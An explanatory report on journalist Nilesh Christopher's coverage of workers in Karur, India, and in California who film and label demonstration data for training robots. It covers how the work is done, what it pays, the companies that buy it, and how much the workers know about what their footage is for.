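# Nilesh Christopher's reporting on India's data-labeling workers

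## Who Nilesh Christopher is and what he has reported on data labeling

Nilesh Christopher is an Indian technology journalist. In November 2025 he reported in the Los Angeles Times on workers in Karur, a small industrial city in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, who film themselves folding towels so that robots can learn the movement. Christopher's *AI robots' 'physical' education* (2025) covers data labeling, the paid work of adding tags, boxes or descriptions to images, video, text or sound so that an AI model can learn from them. It also covers a newer, related job in which workers also perform the actions that the model should copy.

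Christopher began as a daily news reporter at The Economic Times, India's largest business daily, according to his author page at The Juggernaut, *Nilesh Christopher*. He was later South Asia correspondent for Rest of World, a digital publication about technology outside the West, and has freelanced for outlets including Wired, The Atlantic and the BBC. He then spent a year at Harvard on a fellowship for working journalists, as the Atsuko Chiba Nieman Fellow in the class of 2025, according to the Nieman Foundation. By September 2025 he was covering artificial intelligence for the Los Angeles Times, supported by a senior fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Roush, 2025, *Christopher to cover AI for LA Times*). Mediabistro, a media jobs site, lists a nine-month newsroom placement for the following intake of Tarbell fellows. If his placement was the same length, it would have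 ended around the middle of 2026.

Data labeling is a late and fairly small part of his work. One Young World's *Nilesh Christopher*, a biography from a forum for young leaders, is mostly about his reporting on deepfakes in Indian elections. It also mentions reporting on AI and labor, but names no article. In 2025 he also investigated caste bias in OpenAI's models. There is no known article of his about annotators, the people who label data, in The Economic Times, Rest of World or Wired. He has published three articles on the subject, all in the Los Angeles Times within seven months, and only one is about workers in India.

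### The three reports

The Karur report ran in print on November 2, 2025. The Denver Gazette published the same article as *Inside the race to train AI robots how to act human*, probably the headline the Los Angeles Times used online. A little under half of the article is about Karur. For that part, Christopher relies on two employees and the founder of one company, Objectways, which collects and labels data for AI developers. The rest surveys the wider business of recording movement, much of which is American.

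Four months later he reported on similar work in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times published this second article online on March 12, 2026, as *Why people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies to do chores*, and in print on March 15 as *Showing robots the ropes, step by step* (Christopher, 2026). It opens in a downtown café, where a manager from Instawork, a San Francisco staffing firm, hands out headbands with phone mounts. Salvador Arciga, one of more than 50 people the firm hired that day, takes his headband home, straps his phone to his forehead and cleans his kitchen.

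Arciga's instructions are fairly strict. Each clip must last between two and 15 minutes, and he must say aloud what he is doing, in either English or Spanish, according to *Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies* (2026), as reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. His narration presumably saves work for annotators, who would otherwise have to match words to actions later.

Sunain, a startup that also records people in Los Angeles, wants them to behave as they normally would, interruptions included. Someone who hears a tap running in the bathroom while cooking, for example, should leave the stove, turn off the tap and come back. Azzam and Samra Ahmed, a couple in Pasadena, cook, watch Netflix and play table tennis for Sunain with cameras on their heads and wrists. Reviewers rejected one of their cooking videos because steam had blocked the picture, and the Ahmeds have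 avoided steamy dishes since. A rule that protects the quality of footage can also narrow what the footage covers, in this case leaving robots without examples of steamy kitchens to learn from.

The third article, from May 31, 2026, appeared online as *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley teaching humanoids how to make your morning coffee* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) and in print as *How to train your robot, over and over* (Christopher, 2026). It is set in Hayward, California, at a test facility that belongs to Encord, a San Francisco data company. The Karur report also mentions Encord, as a company that contracts with Objectways. The Hayward workers mostly steer robot arms through a task, rather than doing it with their own hands, while equipment records the movement. The industry calls this method teleoperation.

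Fernando Flores, a senior robotic pilot, can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot and starts again. Encord has built a replica of an American home with a furnished living room, kitchen and bathroom, where other pilots open and close refrigerator doors, sort silverware or whisk liquid in a bowl. One operator plugs blue cables into a server rack all day because companies want robots that can help build data centers. After repeating the coffee task enough times, Flores moves the dish rack and rearranges the plates behind the machine so that a robot won't get stuck in a kitchen that looks different.

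Outlets outside Los Angeles have republished all three articles, often under new headlines and without Christopher's name. The Star took the March article from dpa, a German news agency. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* is the May article with a reworked ending. A search for reports on people who train robots by doing chores can turn up half a dozen that seem separate, but several will be versions of these three articles.

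### Why AI models need human work

The three articles concern physical AI, the industry's name for AI that controls robots and other machines. An engineering graduate in Karur folds towels to help train such systems.

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds it an example, compares its output with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In a chatbot's first round of training, the text itself supplies the right answers. The computer hides the next word of a sentence, the model predicts it, and the hidden word is the answer. This works on almost everything people have written online, so language models could get a long way before anyone had to label anything. When the answer is not already in the data, developers have to pay people to add it. Yang (2026), in *An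 AI job boom*, calls the whole field "data work", including testing and moderating material as well as labeling it.

Annotation, or labeling, starts with existing data. A street photograph may show a pedestrian, but the file holds only colored dots, so an annotator draws a box around the figure and tags it "pedestrian". During training, the model draws its own box on the same photograph and is adjusted to reduce the difference between the two. Driverless cars depend on this kind of labeled data, and a good deal of it comes from rural India. An Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in the Taipei Times (2026) describes Kerketta, an annotator in the state of Jharkhand who also helps on the family farm. According to the report, rural annotators label hundreds of images, videos and documents in an eight-hour shift.

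Some labeling work is complex. An article on the website of iMerit, an Indian-founded data company, describes a dentist who left the clinic and began labeling medical documents. Generative AI, which produces text or images, also needs labels for specialized subjects. AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), published in Dawn, explains that people must sort and annotate thousands of examples before a system can learn to write an autopsy report.

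Demonstration data must be made before there is anything to label. They are recordings of people, or of robots controlled by people, doing a task that a robot should learn. A radio report on Michigan Public (2025) describes a researcher named Kim, who trains a robot that runs on an AI model called OpenVLA. A person guides the robot through a task 50 or 100 times, using two joysticks, one for each of its arms. Each moment of the recording pairs the robot's camera images with the arm movements the operator made. Training treats those movements as the right answer for those images, much as it treats the hidden word as the right answer for a sentence.

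Egocentric video, the industry's term for video from a head-mounted camera, supplies only part of that pair. It shows what a human hand did, but not how hard the hand squeezed or what a robot's gripper, with its different shape and joints, should do in the same place. Christopher also notes in the May article that torque, force and grip are missing. Some companies are trying to fill this gap with wrist cameras that follow the hand up close and bodysuits that register pressure. Plain video is probably attractive because people can record it in their own kitchens with just a phone and a headband.

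Christopher describes an industry that has moved from phones on foreheads to robot rigs, but his description of Hayward suggests that the shift is incomplete. In another corner of the Hayward building, people in smart glasses were sorting plastic plates and picking up playing cards by hand, so at least one company that owns the expensive rigs still wants the cheap footage.

Companies also seem to differ over what to do with failures. Flores deletes the recording when the coffee spills, and he says that more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds make for bad data. That fits a method in which the model copies whatever is in the recording, since it would copy the spills too. But Ali Ansari, the founder of Micro1, another company that sells robot training data, described a different approach in the Karur report. According to the Denver Gazette version, the AI learns from videos of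 successful and failed attempts together. The failed attempts are useful only if the model can distinguish them from the successful ones, so a person or an automatic check has to label them.

It is hard to judge from the articles how long robots will need this much human effort, because most of the people who describe the need make their living from it. Encord, Sunain and Micro1 all sell recordings of movement. Mohammad Musa, who founded the annotation company Deepen AI, is a partial exception. He told Christopher that developers already mix real recordings with synthetic (computer-generated) data, and that automation and simulation are reducing the industry's dependence on workers outside the West. His account deserves some weight because it is not an obvious thing for the head of an annotation company to volunteer.

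Feedback data are human ratings or corrections of a model's answers, which developers use to adjust the model's behavior after its initial training. For example, a chatbot might write two fluent replies to a question about a rash, one of them more careful about when to see a doctor, and a person marks the better reply. In a common version of the method, the developer collects many such choices, trains a second model to predict which reply people will prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot toward replies that the second model scores highly. The developer pays for the rater's judgment. Jason Saltzman of the market research firm CB Insights told Christopher, in the article that The Star reprinted, that people supply "ground truth, judgement or structured feedback" that models cannot yet reliably produce themselves.

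Christopher's reports describe labeling and demonstration. In Karur the same team does both, filming the towels and then annotating the film, while in Los Angeles and Hayward he concentrates on the people who make the recordings. He doesn't describe anyone in any of the three places whose job is to give feedback on a chatbot's answers. That work may well go on in the same offices, though. Christopher writes that Objectways has more than 2,000 employees, and that only about half of them label what the sensors on robots and driverless cars record. The other half work on generative AI, but he doesn't describe what they do.

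## How workers in Karur record and label training data for robots

Naveen Kumar, 28, has an engineering degree and has worked at Objectways for six years. In the Denver Gazette version of the November 2025 report, he stands at a desk in Karur with a GoPro camera on his forehead. Using only his right hand, he picks up a hand towel from a basket on the right side of the desk. He shakes it straight with both hands, folds it three times and puts it in the left corner. If he takes more than a minute or misses a step, he starts again.

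The rules make the clips nearly identical, presumably on purpose. If Kumar sometimes reached with his left hand, the footage would mix two methods, and a model trained on only a few hundred examples would learn either one less easily.

Objectways sent 200 towel videos to its client in the United States. At one minute each, that is at most 3 hours and 20 minutes of footage. Making it probably took much more work. Kumar told Christopher that the team sometimes has to delete nearly 150 or 200 videos because of small errors in folding or placing. Christopher doesn't say whether those deletions came out of this order. If they did, the team folded close to 400 towels to deliver 200 videos. The deletions suggest that somebody checks the clips after filming, since a worker who noticed the mistake at the time would have started over.

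The pace was faster by mid-2026. AFP's *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes Rani N., another engineering graduate at Objectways, who records about 90 towel-folding videos a day. At around four minutes each, they add up to about six hours of footage, nearly twice the length of the 200-video order. She folds on almost every spot on a bed, so her instructions seem to call for some variety. People who film for Objectways at home use an app that blares "hands not detected" when their hands leave the picture, so they don't discover the mistake 150 videos later.

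### Turning the footage into labeled data

After filming, Kumar and his team annotate the videos. They draw boxes around different parts of the picture, tag the towels, label whether the arm moved left or right, and classify each gesture.

ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida* describes the same kind of work near Delhi. A 23-year-old annotator there follows a parcel drone through a video frame by frame, drawing a box around it and tagging it, and then opens the next of several hundred videos. Siddhartha Chandurkar, who runs a company that builds AI models, told ThePrint that an annotator has to label a phone even when a hand partly covers it, so that the model learns it is still a phone. A towel is harder to label than a phone because its outline changes with every fold and a hand covers part of it most of the time.

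The gesture labels divide a minute of video into named steps. A developer can use them to train a model to recognize a fold, or search them for every fold in the collection without watching the rest. Because the script fixes the order of the steps, Kumar's team probably spends much of its time marking where each one begins and ends.

Even a fully labeled video doesn't specify how a robot should move its own arm. Christopher doesn't explain how the client derives those movements, but *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several methods. In one, software estimates the position of the person's hand in each frame, then converts the hand's path into one the robot's gripper can follow. If the software misjudges depth from a single camera, or an object hides the fingers, the error can enter the training data as a wrong movement, which is a good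 reason for the app to insist on visible hands.

### What each kind of recording gives a robot

Kumar's colleagues also annotate videos of robots. Objectways' founder, Ravi Shankar, told Christopher that the company had recently filmed and labeled robot arms folding cardboard boxes and T-shirts and picking out objects of certain colors. It had then started on footage of more advanced humanoid robots sorting and folding towels and clothes and putting them in different corners of a table. The team had to annotate 15,000 of these videos, 75 times the number of towel clips the American client had ordered.

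In this job, workers watch robots and judge their performance. Kavin, a 27-year-old employee, said that the robot's arms sometimes throw the clothes or scatter the stack. Kumar's clips contain no such errors because he deletes even small ones, so a model trained only on his footage would have no examples of a robot's typical mistakes. Christopher doesn't say whether the robots were acting on their own or under a person's control, but Kavin's remark that they were learning quickly suggests that at least some were acting on their own. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans*, a reprint of a New York Times article from August 2026, describes the task more clearly: Objectways annotators watch footage from driverless cars and humanoids and judge the AI model's performance frame by frame.

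Teleoperation also records the exact commands that moved the robot, which a camera on a person's forehead can't capture. Ali Ansari of Micro1 told Christopher that this method was increasingly used to collect robot data. The operator can sit beside the robot or in another country. Ulrik Stig Hansen, a co-founder of Encord, described plans for warehouses in Eastern Europe where large teams would use joysticks to guide robots located around the world.

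The Karur report uses "arm farms" to mean sites of this kind, but in The Star's version of the Los Angeles report, an arm farm is a facility where hundreds of people film themselves opening doors or folding laundry. Objectways' studio in Karur is an arm farm only in the second sense. The Los Angeles report also mentions more than 40 state-owned centers in China where people in virtual reality headsets operate robots, which are closer to Hansen's warehouses.

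Teleoperation is expensive. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) put the price of even a low-cost station at about $20,000, and a trained operator has to work it for the full length of the recording. To test whether the expense is worth it at the start of training, they trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. They then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks. The copy that started with human video did better, especially on tasks it had not been trained on. This is good news for companies that sell footage of people, though both copies still went through the robot demonstrations, which connect what a model has learned to the arms and cameras of a particular machine.

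Christopher writes that data on the physical world, such as how much force it takes to fold a napkin, are harder to get than the online material that chatbots learned from. This is right about force, but the internet has plenty of video of people using their hands. Ma and colleagues took their human footage from HumanNet, a collection of a million hours of human activity from the web, more than 800,000 of them filmed in the first person. Like Kumar's clips, that video lacks robot commands and a full record of force. It also shows whatever people happened to film, so a client that wants 200 right-handed towel folds from the same angle has to order them.

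Force may matter less than Christopher's napkin example suggests. A visitor to the robotics company Physical Intelligence told Scientific American that the company's robots have no force sensors. The visitor had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require them, but more demonstrations were enough. However, people gave those demonstrations by operating the robots remotely, so the data included the robots' own movements, which Kumar's videos lack.

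Objectways has since adopted a compromise. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes young men in Karur who wear GoPros and hold robot claws while they screw bottle lids off and on. They repeat the task about 100 times, with dozens of metal and plastic bottles. The camera records a gripper instead of five fingers, so software has less to translate, and the worker can move freely without a robot arm.

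### Scripts, and the color of the table

Dev Mandal, 20, started a company in Bengaluru to sell inexpensive Indian labor for recording movement. Potential clients soon asked for help training a robot arm to cook and a robot to plug and unplug cables in data centers. But they wanted a specific robot arm and a certain kind of table with purple lights. He told Christopher that "everything, down to the color of the table" had to follow their instructions. Mandal gave up the business because he couldn't make enough money on those terms, even paying Indian wages.

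There is a reason for the clients' exacting demands. A model learns from pixels, with no information in advance that the table is irrelevant. If the table in the recordings matches the one in the client's laboratory, the model can use its few hundred examples to learn the movement. Ma and colleagues similarly write that the first stage of training benefits from variety, and the second from recordings that match the robot, the camera and the task. Mandal's clients apparently wanted recordings for the second stage.

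His advantage was in wages, but wages were probably a small part of the cost. One $20,000 teleoperation station costs as much as 8,000 hours of home recording at the $2.50 an hour that Objectways was paying in 2026. Equipment set up for one client may also be of little use for the next, who may want a table with green lights instead of purple ones.

Objectways is large enough to spread such costs over many orders. NPR's reporter saw a floor of its building fitted out as a three-bedroom house, and AFP found that the company changes the wallpaper in its fake apartments after several thousand hours of filming, to give clients variety. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, an employee, told NPR that Objectways also pays Americans to film their housework, because most clients for this footage are in the United States and American homes contain different things. He said that many Indian families eat from steel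 plates, and a robot that had learned to grip steel might crush a ceramic plate. This is a good reason to film in American kitchens, although a head-mounted camera wouldn't record how gently a person held the plate.

Sunain, a Los Angeles startup, sells footage of people it has asked to behave naturally, which is nearly the opposite of what Mandal's clients wanted. Its co-founder, Shahbaz Magsi, told Christopher that robots need to understand "the context switching that humans do", such as leaving the stove to turn off a tap. Kumar's script deliberately excludes this, so he never has to decide what to do next. Natural footage includes those decisions and the clutter of real homes, but it is probably slower to label because the annotator doesn't know what is coming.

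Ma and colleagues measured variety by counting the different verb-object pairs in descriptions of their recordings. They found that scripted robot data kept repeating a limited set of pairs, while everyday human video included many rare ones. By that measure, Kumar's 200 clips contain about four pairs: pick up a towel, shake a towel, fold a towel, put down a towel. That may be enough for a client with one robot and one table, but another clip like these would add very little for a company that wants a robot to work in any home.

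### How much labor an hour of video takes

Mohamed Afsar oversees 600 Objectways employees in Coimbatore, a larger city about two hours west of Karur. He told The New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that 200 people can process 70 hours of video a day. At that rate, each hour of video takes nearly three days of one person's work, or about 23 hours if a working day lasts eight hours.

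Clients send in 1,000 hours a day. Processing them would take about 2,860 people, but the company employed 2,600, including 300 hired in the previous month. Many of them also do other work. If half the staff were still working on generative AI, as Christopher reported in 2025, the remaining 1,300 could process about 455 hours a day.

Afsar said the company needs a huge workforce, but the article doesn't explain what happens to the other hours. A queue that grew by 500 hours every day would soon be impossible to clear, so clients may want labels for only part of what they send, or software may handle the easier parts.

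At Afsar's rate, one annotator would need nine or ten working days to label the 200 towel videos. This estimate is rough because a single towel on a desk is probably easier to label than a street full of cars. But Kumar needs only a minute to fold a towel correctly, plus any time he loses to mistakes. Annotation, which Christopher's report covers in two sentences, therefore probably accounts for most of the labor in a towel video.

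### Rating chatbot answers

For a description of how people in India rate a chatbot's answers, it is necessary to look beyond Christopher's reporting.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether AI models give safe and culturally suitable answers in six Asian countries. Twelve annotators in India rated answers for it. The four who worked in Tamil were in four different places in Tamil Nadu, one of them apparently Karur (spelled "Karrur" in the paper). Nothing connects these raters to Objectways; the project's vendors were DesiCrew and Welo Data.

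Each prompt combines a short question with a photograph. A user might ask whether to eat some seeds, with a picture of datura, a poisonous plant native to India. The annotator reads the prompt and the model's answer, and checks that the answer is coherent enough to judge. The annotator then decides whether the answer encourages anything dangerous or illegal in India, and separately whether it respects local customs and beliefs. Bad answers get a severity score from one to five. Anyone who chooses "unsure" has to explain why in writing.

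Three people rate every answer, and they often disagree. Agreement among the Indian raters was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kumar's team has an easier standard to apply, since they can see whether a towel is in the left corner of the desk.

Parrish and colleagues used the ratings to build an automated judge of other models' answers, not to adjust a chatbot directly. Other annotators in India give feedback that does adjust chatbots. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*, citing Business Insider, describes workers who mark a model's output as "helpful" or "natural-sounding", or flag it as wrong, rambling, robotic or offensive. Workers' corrections can also be used to train other kinds of models. In the BBC's *Why AI is being trained in rural India*, Dhanalakshmi Vijay of the data company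 NextWealth corrects a shopping model when it confuses a blue denim jacket with a navy shirt, and the model is trained further on her correction.

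## Which companies buy the work and how the workers stay out of sight

Christopher says only that the client that received Kumar's 200 towel videos is in the United States. Kumar's employer, Objectways, collects demonstration data for Encord. Encord also works with robotics developers, including Dyna Robotics and Physical Intelligence, the latter backed by Jeff Bezos.

Christopher reported that Encord deals with both Objectways and those two developers, but not that the order for the towel videos went through Encord. The data from Karur could therefore go to someone else. TechSpot, a technology news site, combined the facts when it retold the story, writing that Encord works with Objectways and similar firms to collect data for clients "including Physical Intelligence and Dyna Robotics". That may be true, but Christopher didn't report it.

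In May 2026 Encord told Christopher that it couldn't name most of its clients. It did name Toyota Research Institute and Weave, whose laundry-folding robots are already in a few homes. Weave would obviously have a use for towel videos, but so would any other company that wants a robot to fold laundry.

Objectways is similarly discreet about its clients. It lists Fortune 500 companies as clients, according to AFP, and works with Amazon SageMaker, a platform for machine learning models. The New York Times article that The Star reprinted describes the clients as mainly American but names none of them.

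The supply chain also continues below Objectways. AFP found a subcontractor in the state of Andhra Pradesh, Qanat Consulting Services, with 2,000 contributors, some of whom wear motion sensors on their wrists, hands and legs. Qanat supplies about a dozen larger data firms. A recording could pass through Qanat, Objectways and Encord before it reached a robotics developer, although no reporter has followed a video along the whole route. Each seller probably has a commercial reason to avoid naming its customer, since its own supplier might otherwise approach that customer directly.

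Christopher and AFP call the founder of Objectways Ravi Shankar, and The New York Times calls him Ravi Rajalingam. The two names almost certainly refer to the same man, since both belong to a head of Objectways who grew up in Tamil Nadu. Many Tamils use their father's given name in place of a surname, so the reporters may have picked different parts of a longer name. He started the company in 2019 in Karur, his hometown, and his wife hired the first 20 employees. Kumar, who had worked there for six years by November 2025, must have joined at about the time the company started.

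The Karur report also covers three other companies. Deepen AI, in California, annotates data. Micro1 collects it by having people steer robots and by paying people in Brazil, Argentina, India and the United States to wear smart glasses during everyday activities. Scale AI, a data company in which Meta has invested, has collected 100,000 hours of footage through a laboratory in San Francisco.

Figure AI, by contrast, builds humanoid robots and needs this kind of data for itself. It has arranged with Brookfield, a real estate company, to film inside 100,000 homes, and said it would spend much of the $1 billion it had raised on first-person human data. Tutor Intelligence, a robotics company in Massachusetts, also gathers its own data, from 100 robots operated by people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. Developers like these can record data without a vendor, though they may still need one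 to label it.

### The $38 billion forecast

Developers are paying for this footage because they expect to sell a lot of robots. In the Karur report, Christopher writes that the chipmaker Nvidia projects a humanoid robot market of $38 billion over the next decade. In the May 2026 report, he attributes the same figure to Goldman Sachs.

The forecast comes from analysts at Goldman Sachs (2024), who raised their estimate for 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion. A year later, Nvidia opened an announcement of new robot-training software with the $38 billion figure and gave no source for it. Robotics and Automation News' *Nvidia releases new blueprint for humanoid robotics developers* has nearly the same text, but credits Goldman Sachs and extends the period to two decades. Christopher probably mistook Nvidia's unsourced figure for the company's own projection.

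The figure was also more than two years old when he used it again in May. That month, Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) gave a forecast less than half as large. The two are not strictly comparable, because Goldman estimated the total addressable market (potential demand) and Interact Analysis estimated revenue. But much of the difference is in the number of robots. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) forecasts shipments of 1.4 million, while Interact Analysis forecasts just over 700,000. Tesla plans to make up to a million a year at one factory in Fremont, a plan Christopher calls "unbelievable".

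None of these figures forecasts spending on data, but The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) estimates that robotics laboratories may spend over $1.5 billion in three years on between 100 million and one billion hours of footage. A billion hours for $1.5 billion would be $1.50 an hour, less than the $2.50 that Objectways pays people just to film themselves at home, so the laboratories will either spend much more or get far fewer hours.

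### Whether workers know what they are training

People who write about data labeling often call it hidden work. They can mean that users of AI don't know about the workers, that the workers don't know what their labels are for, that contracts forbid them to talk, or that official statistics don't count them. Any of these can be true without the others.

The workers in Karur know what their labels are for. Kavin, who annotates the videos of robots folding clothes, told Christopher that in five or ten years robots would be able to do all the jobs, leaving none for people like him. Hari Prasad, a 25-year-old engineering graduate at Objectways, told The New York Times, "We need a man to train the robot."

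Earlier research also suggests that annotators in Indian offices have a fair idea of what they are helping to build. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) focuses on 25 annotators in India, most of whom labeled images and video for carmakers. The three researchers, who worked at Google, also interviewed ten people who ran or managed annotation companies and 12 engineers, most of them AI practitioners. The annotators were often engineering graduates who saw the job as a way into advanced AI, such as self-driving cars.

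The annotators had no say in the work. Clients and managers set the deadlines, and once annotators could finish a day's tasks, companies commonly raised the target. Wang and colleagues' evidence is more about power than secrecy, although they call the annotators' work "made hidden". They found the annotators through a recruitment agency and interviewed them in English, so we can probably learn little from the study about people who film themselves at home or on a factory floor.

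Reporters reached some of those people in 2026. The India Forum article, which first appeared on openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 workers at two garment factories near Delhi. A startup called Egolab.AI had supplied the factories with head-mounted cameras, and for about two weeks in March and April supervisors told workers to wear them. At one factory, human resources staff said the footage would show clients the quality of the clothes and bring in more orders. A tailor and his friends didn't believe this, so they pried open the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands, their work and their conversations.

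Some managers knew no more than the tailors did. One human resources manager said that senior management hadn't explained the cameras, so staff told workers that the footage was for training future employees. Egolab promised in its sales presentation that workers took part voluntarily and could withdraw at any time. Most of the consent rules in India's 2023 data protection law don't take effect until mid-2027, so the workers had little legal protection. They took the cameras off whenever they could, and both factories gave up the project.

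By contrast, Instawork told the market vendors in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) that their footage would train robots. Instawork is the staffing firm that hands out headbands in Christopher's Los Angeles report. Sushmitha, a tailor with her own shop, said the company had even told her that a robot might one day do her job. She told Kava that this "doesn't feel okay", but she was getting paid.

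The vendors had nothing in writing. Instawork said that contributors could withdraw and ask it to delete their data, but none of the workers Kava interviewed had heard of this. Workers may know that a video will train a robot without knowing who will own it, how long the owner will keep it or how to get it back.

Christopher's report is good evidence against the claim that annotators don't know what they are training, at least for employees in Objectways' own offices. There may be exceptions even in Karur, where AFP saw eight people in a textile factory wearing head cameras and smart glasses from Objectways but didn't report what they had been told.

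### Confidentiality agreements

Some annotators work under much stricter rules. Josh Dzieza, a journalist who investigated the industry, called it "extremely opaque" in a 2023 interview on NPR Illinois. He said companies tell workers not to discuss their jobs even with coworkers and give projects code names, so an annotator may not know who the customer is. Wang and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, project management and quality control among the things annotation companies offer their clients.

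Objectways evidently doesn't demand complete silence from its employees. They spoke to Christopher under their own names, and Kumar described the job in detail, including which hand picks up the towel. The company has since let in reporters from AFP, NPR and The New York Times. It sells data services, so it stands to gain from the attention, and the employees reporters meet there may not be the unhappiest ones.

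Still, an employer can let workers describe a task but forbid them to name the client. The coverage of Objectways fits that pattern. It names workers and describes their tasks in detail but doesn't identify a buyer, so any confidentiality in Karur appears to hide the buyer. Christopher doesn't mention a confidentiality agreement there, so it is a guess that one exists. Encord's statement that it couldn't share most names is better evidence of a promise to clients, but it concerns Encord's contracts, not Kumar's.

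### Counting the workers

Christopher gives no official count of annotators in India. Neither do AFP or The New York Times, which rely on companies for their numbers. Dzieza said in 2023 that even a worldwide estimate was extremely hard to find, and that "millions" was the figure he had heard most often.

The companies' figures can't be added together to get the total number of workers. Objectways had 2,600 employees in August 2026, but that presumably leaves out the freelancers who film for it at home. Qanat's 2,000 contributors may also be on other firms' lists. Awign, an Indian gig-work company, has a network of more than 1.5 million people, according to Kava, but it records only a little over 1,000 hours of first-person video a day, which about a thousand people could produce by filming for an hour each.

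An official survey would also have trouble counting these workers. If it asked people for their main job, it would probably record Sushmitha as a tailor and miss the data work she does with a camera on her head. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who films herself slicing mangoes for Objectways in Chennai, might be recorded as a housewife, which is what AFP calls her. Kumar should be easier to count because he has a full-time job, but only if the survey separates annotation from other computer work.

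The Indian government knows about the industry and praises data labeling as a source of employment in its national AI strategy, as Wang and colleagues note. S. Krishnan, the official who leads the information technology ministry, told The New York Times that India should avoid adding too many AI jobs that could disappear as back-office jobs did. It would be hard to tell whether that was happening without a regular count of the workers. But Christopher doesn't discuss labor statistics, so his report isn't evidence for or against a gap in them.

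### What users can see

The claim that users don't know about the workers gets the most support from Christopher's reporting, though mostly indirectly. He notes in the Karur report that people often seem to control Tesla's Optimus robots remotely at company events. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay about robot demonstrations, describes operators who stayed behind the stage so that the robots would appear to act on their own. It also describes a robot race where four engineers worked around a single humanoid, two of them steering it by keyboard and remote.

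An audience could see those operators if they stepped out from behind the stage, but an annotator has usually finished the work before the product exists. Christopher doesn't interview anyone who owns a household robot, and few people owned one in 2025, so his report can't establish what owners know about the annotators. Readers of the report learn Kumar's name, age and employer, but the owner of a towel-folding robot would have no way to check whether it was trained on his videos.

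## Pay, working conditions and small-town employment

Christopher doesn't report any wages in his Karur article, including what Naveen Kumar earns for folding towels or labeling the videos. The version in the Arizona Daily Star uses the phrase "India's inexpensive labor" twice, both times about Dev Mandal's failed company in Bengaluru.

Other reporters have since found out what Objectways pays. According to the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, its entry-level office jobs pay about $210 to $260 a month, and people who film themselves at home get $2.50 for each hour of usable footage. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who films her housework in Chennai, earns 250 rupees an hour, according to the AFP report that Dawn published as *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). AFP converts this to "just over two dollars", so this is probably the same rate, rounded differently.

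Office work pays less per hour than filming at home. An employee who works eight hours a day, six days a week, works about 208 hours a month and earns $1.01 to $1.25 an hour. A five-day week would raise that to between $1.21 and $1.50. But freelancers earn nothing for footage that Objectways can't use. Someone who needs two hours to produce one usable hour makes $1.25 an hour, no more than an office employee, and has no guarantee of work the following week.

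Christopher does report the pay in Los Angeles, where Instawork offered Salvador Arciga $80 for two hours of footage. That is $40 an hour, 16 times the $2.50 figure.

The comparison is rough because Instawork and Objectways are different companies and may have different clients. Both rates also leave out the time people lose to rejected clips, and some of the Los Angeles workers complained that it took longer than they expected to get footage the company would pay for. Above all, living costs are far higher in Los Angeles. Arciga's $40 is roughly twice the city's minimum wage, and $2.50 is about twice what an Objectways office employee makes in an hour, so the two offers look fairly similar relative to ordinary local pay. The gap is still large in absolute terms. Azzam and Samra Ahmed each earned $1,200 by filming their chores in Pasadena, about five months' salary for a new employee in Karur.

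| Work | Reported pay | Approximate pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming at home, Los Angeles (Instawork) | $80 for two hours of footage | $40 | The Star |
| Filming at home, India (Objectways) | $2.50 per usable hour | $2.50 | The Star |
| Small-town data work (NextWealth) | $275–550 a month | $1.32–2.64 | Taipei Times |
| Entry-level office work (Objectways) | $210–260 a month | $1.01–1.25 | The Star |
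| Sewing in a garment factory near Delhi | 18,500 rupees a month | $0.94 | The India Forum |
| Annotation in Noida, near Delhi (Anolytics) | 10,000–15,000 rupees a month | $0.51–0.76 | ThePrint |

The hourly figures for monthly salaries are based on 208 hours a month and 95 rupees to the dollar. They probably overstate pay least for NextWealth's lowest-paid staff, since the company's range seems to cover all employees, including experienced ones.

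The annotators in Noida earn less than the tailor, whose factory raised wages after strikes in April 2026. Even before the strikes, he made 15,108 rupees a month, slightly more than the top of Anolytics' pay range.

### Why the work moved to small towns

Karur has around 440,000 people. Christopher puts it about 300 miles south of Bengaluru, but the two cities are roughly 145 miles apart in a straight line and around 300 kilometers (a little under 190 miles) by road. Someone probably wrote miles instead of kilometers.

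Companies were sending office work to towns like Karur long before they sent robot-training work there. The BBC, which calls the practice "cloud farming", reports that DesiCrew, founded in 2005, and NextWealth, founded in 2008, began with ordinary outsourced work and later added AI work. Staff and office space cost less in small towns. Mythily Ramesh, a co-founder of NextWealth, said that 60% of India's graduates come from small towns, while most IT companies hire only in the big cities. NextWealth employs 5,000 people in 11 small-town offices and gets about 70% of its work from the United States.

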